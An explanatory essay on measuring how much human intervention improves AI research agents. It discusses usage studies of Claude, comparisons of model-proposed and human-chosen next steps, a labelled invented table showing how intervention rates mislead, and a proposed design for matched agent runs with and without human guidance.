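Scientists seem to use Claude less for ideas than for analysis, particularly in Claude Code. A survey of 528 scientists who actively use AI had similar results, though one source measured sessions and the other hours. A hypothesis that comes up during data analysis may also count as analysis. Anthropic kept only subject and task labels to protect the scientists' privacy, so the study can't show who proposed or rejected an idea.

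Earlier studies of Claude conversations looked at how people share work with the AI. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), 57% of use was "augmentation", where the AI collaborates with a person, and 43% was "automation", where it performs the task directly. For November 2025, Anthropic (2026) put the shares at 52% and 45%. These figures cover all kinds of use, from homework to business, and a conversation can be collaborative without any change of direction.

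According to gentic.news, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compared the next step that a model proposed in research sessions with the one the human chose. The best model's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Gentic.news also reports that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

Selective intervention could help even if the model has the better next step in 64 out of 100 cases and the person in the other 36. If the person overrules the model 20 times and is right in 14 of them, the better step is taken 72 times, compared with 64 without intervention. If the person overruled the model every time, that number would fall to 36. The value of the guidance depends on knowing when to intervene, which an average over all steps doesn't measure. A better next step may also be routine, so the comparison provides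 little evidence about unexpected ideas.

### Why intervention rates don't measure the benefit

Comparing logged tasks with and without interventions would probably be misleading, because people step in more often when a task is hard or already going badly. Here is an invented example in which intervention helps with both easy and hard tasks.

| Tasks | With intervention | Without intervention |
|---|---|---|
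| Easy | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) |
| All | 51 of 100 succeed (51%) | 76 of 100 succeed (76%) |

Overall, the tasks with interventions succeed much less often, even though every intervention raised the chance of success. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI did, removes part of this problem. But two five-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, and a researcher who sees an agent struggling knows things that aren't in the log.

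Asking the researchers doesn't solve the problem either. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People who can't reliably judge how much an agent speeds up their work may also misjudge how much their own suggestions improved the result.

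Common definitions would at least make the companies' figures comparable. OpenAI reports interventions per task, while Anthropic reports levels of automation, and one can't be converted into the other. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose shared metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight, because they find that existing data may not reflect how automation works in practice.

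None of these records includes matched runs without guidance. The companies could create some from their existing work by saving an agent's state just before a person intervenes, then continuing several copies with the person's message and several without it. Judges would compare the results without knowing which copies received the message. The copies without it should get extra computation to match the cost of the person's time. At the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid researchers, ten minutes of a person's time costs $25, which would pay for about six more hours of their agent's model calls.
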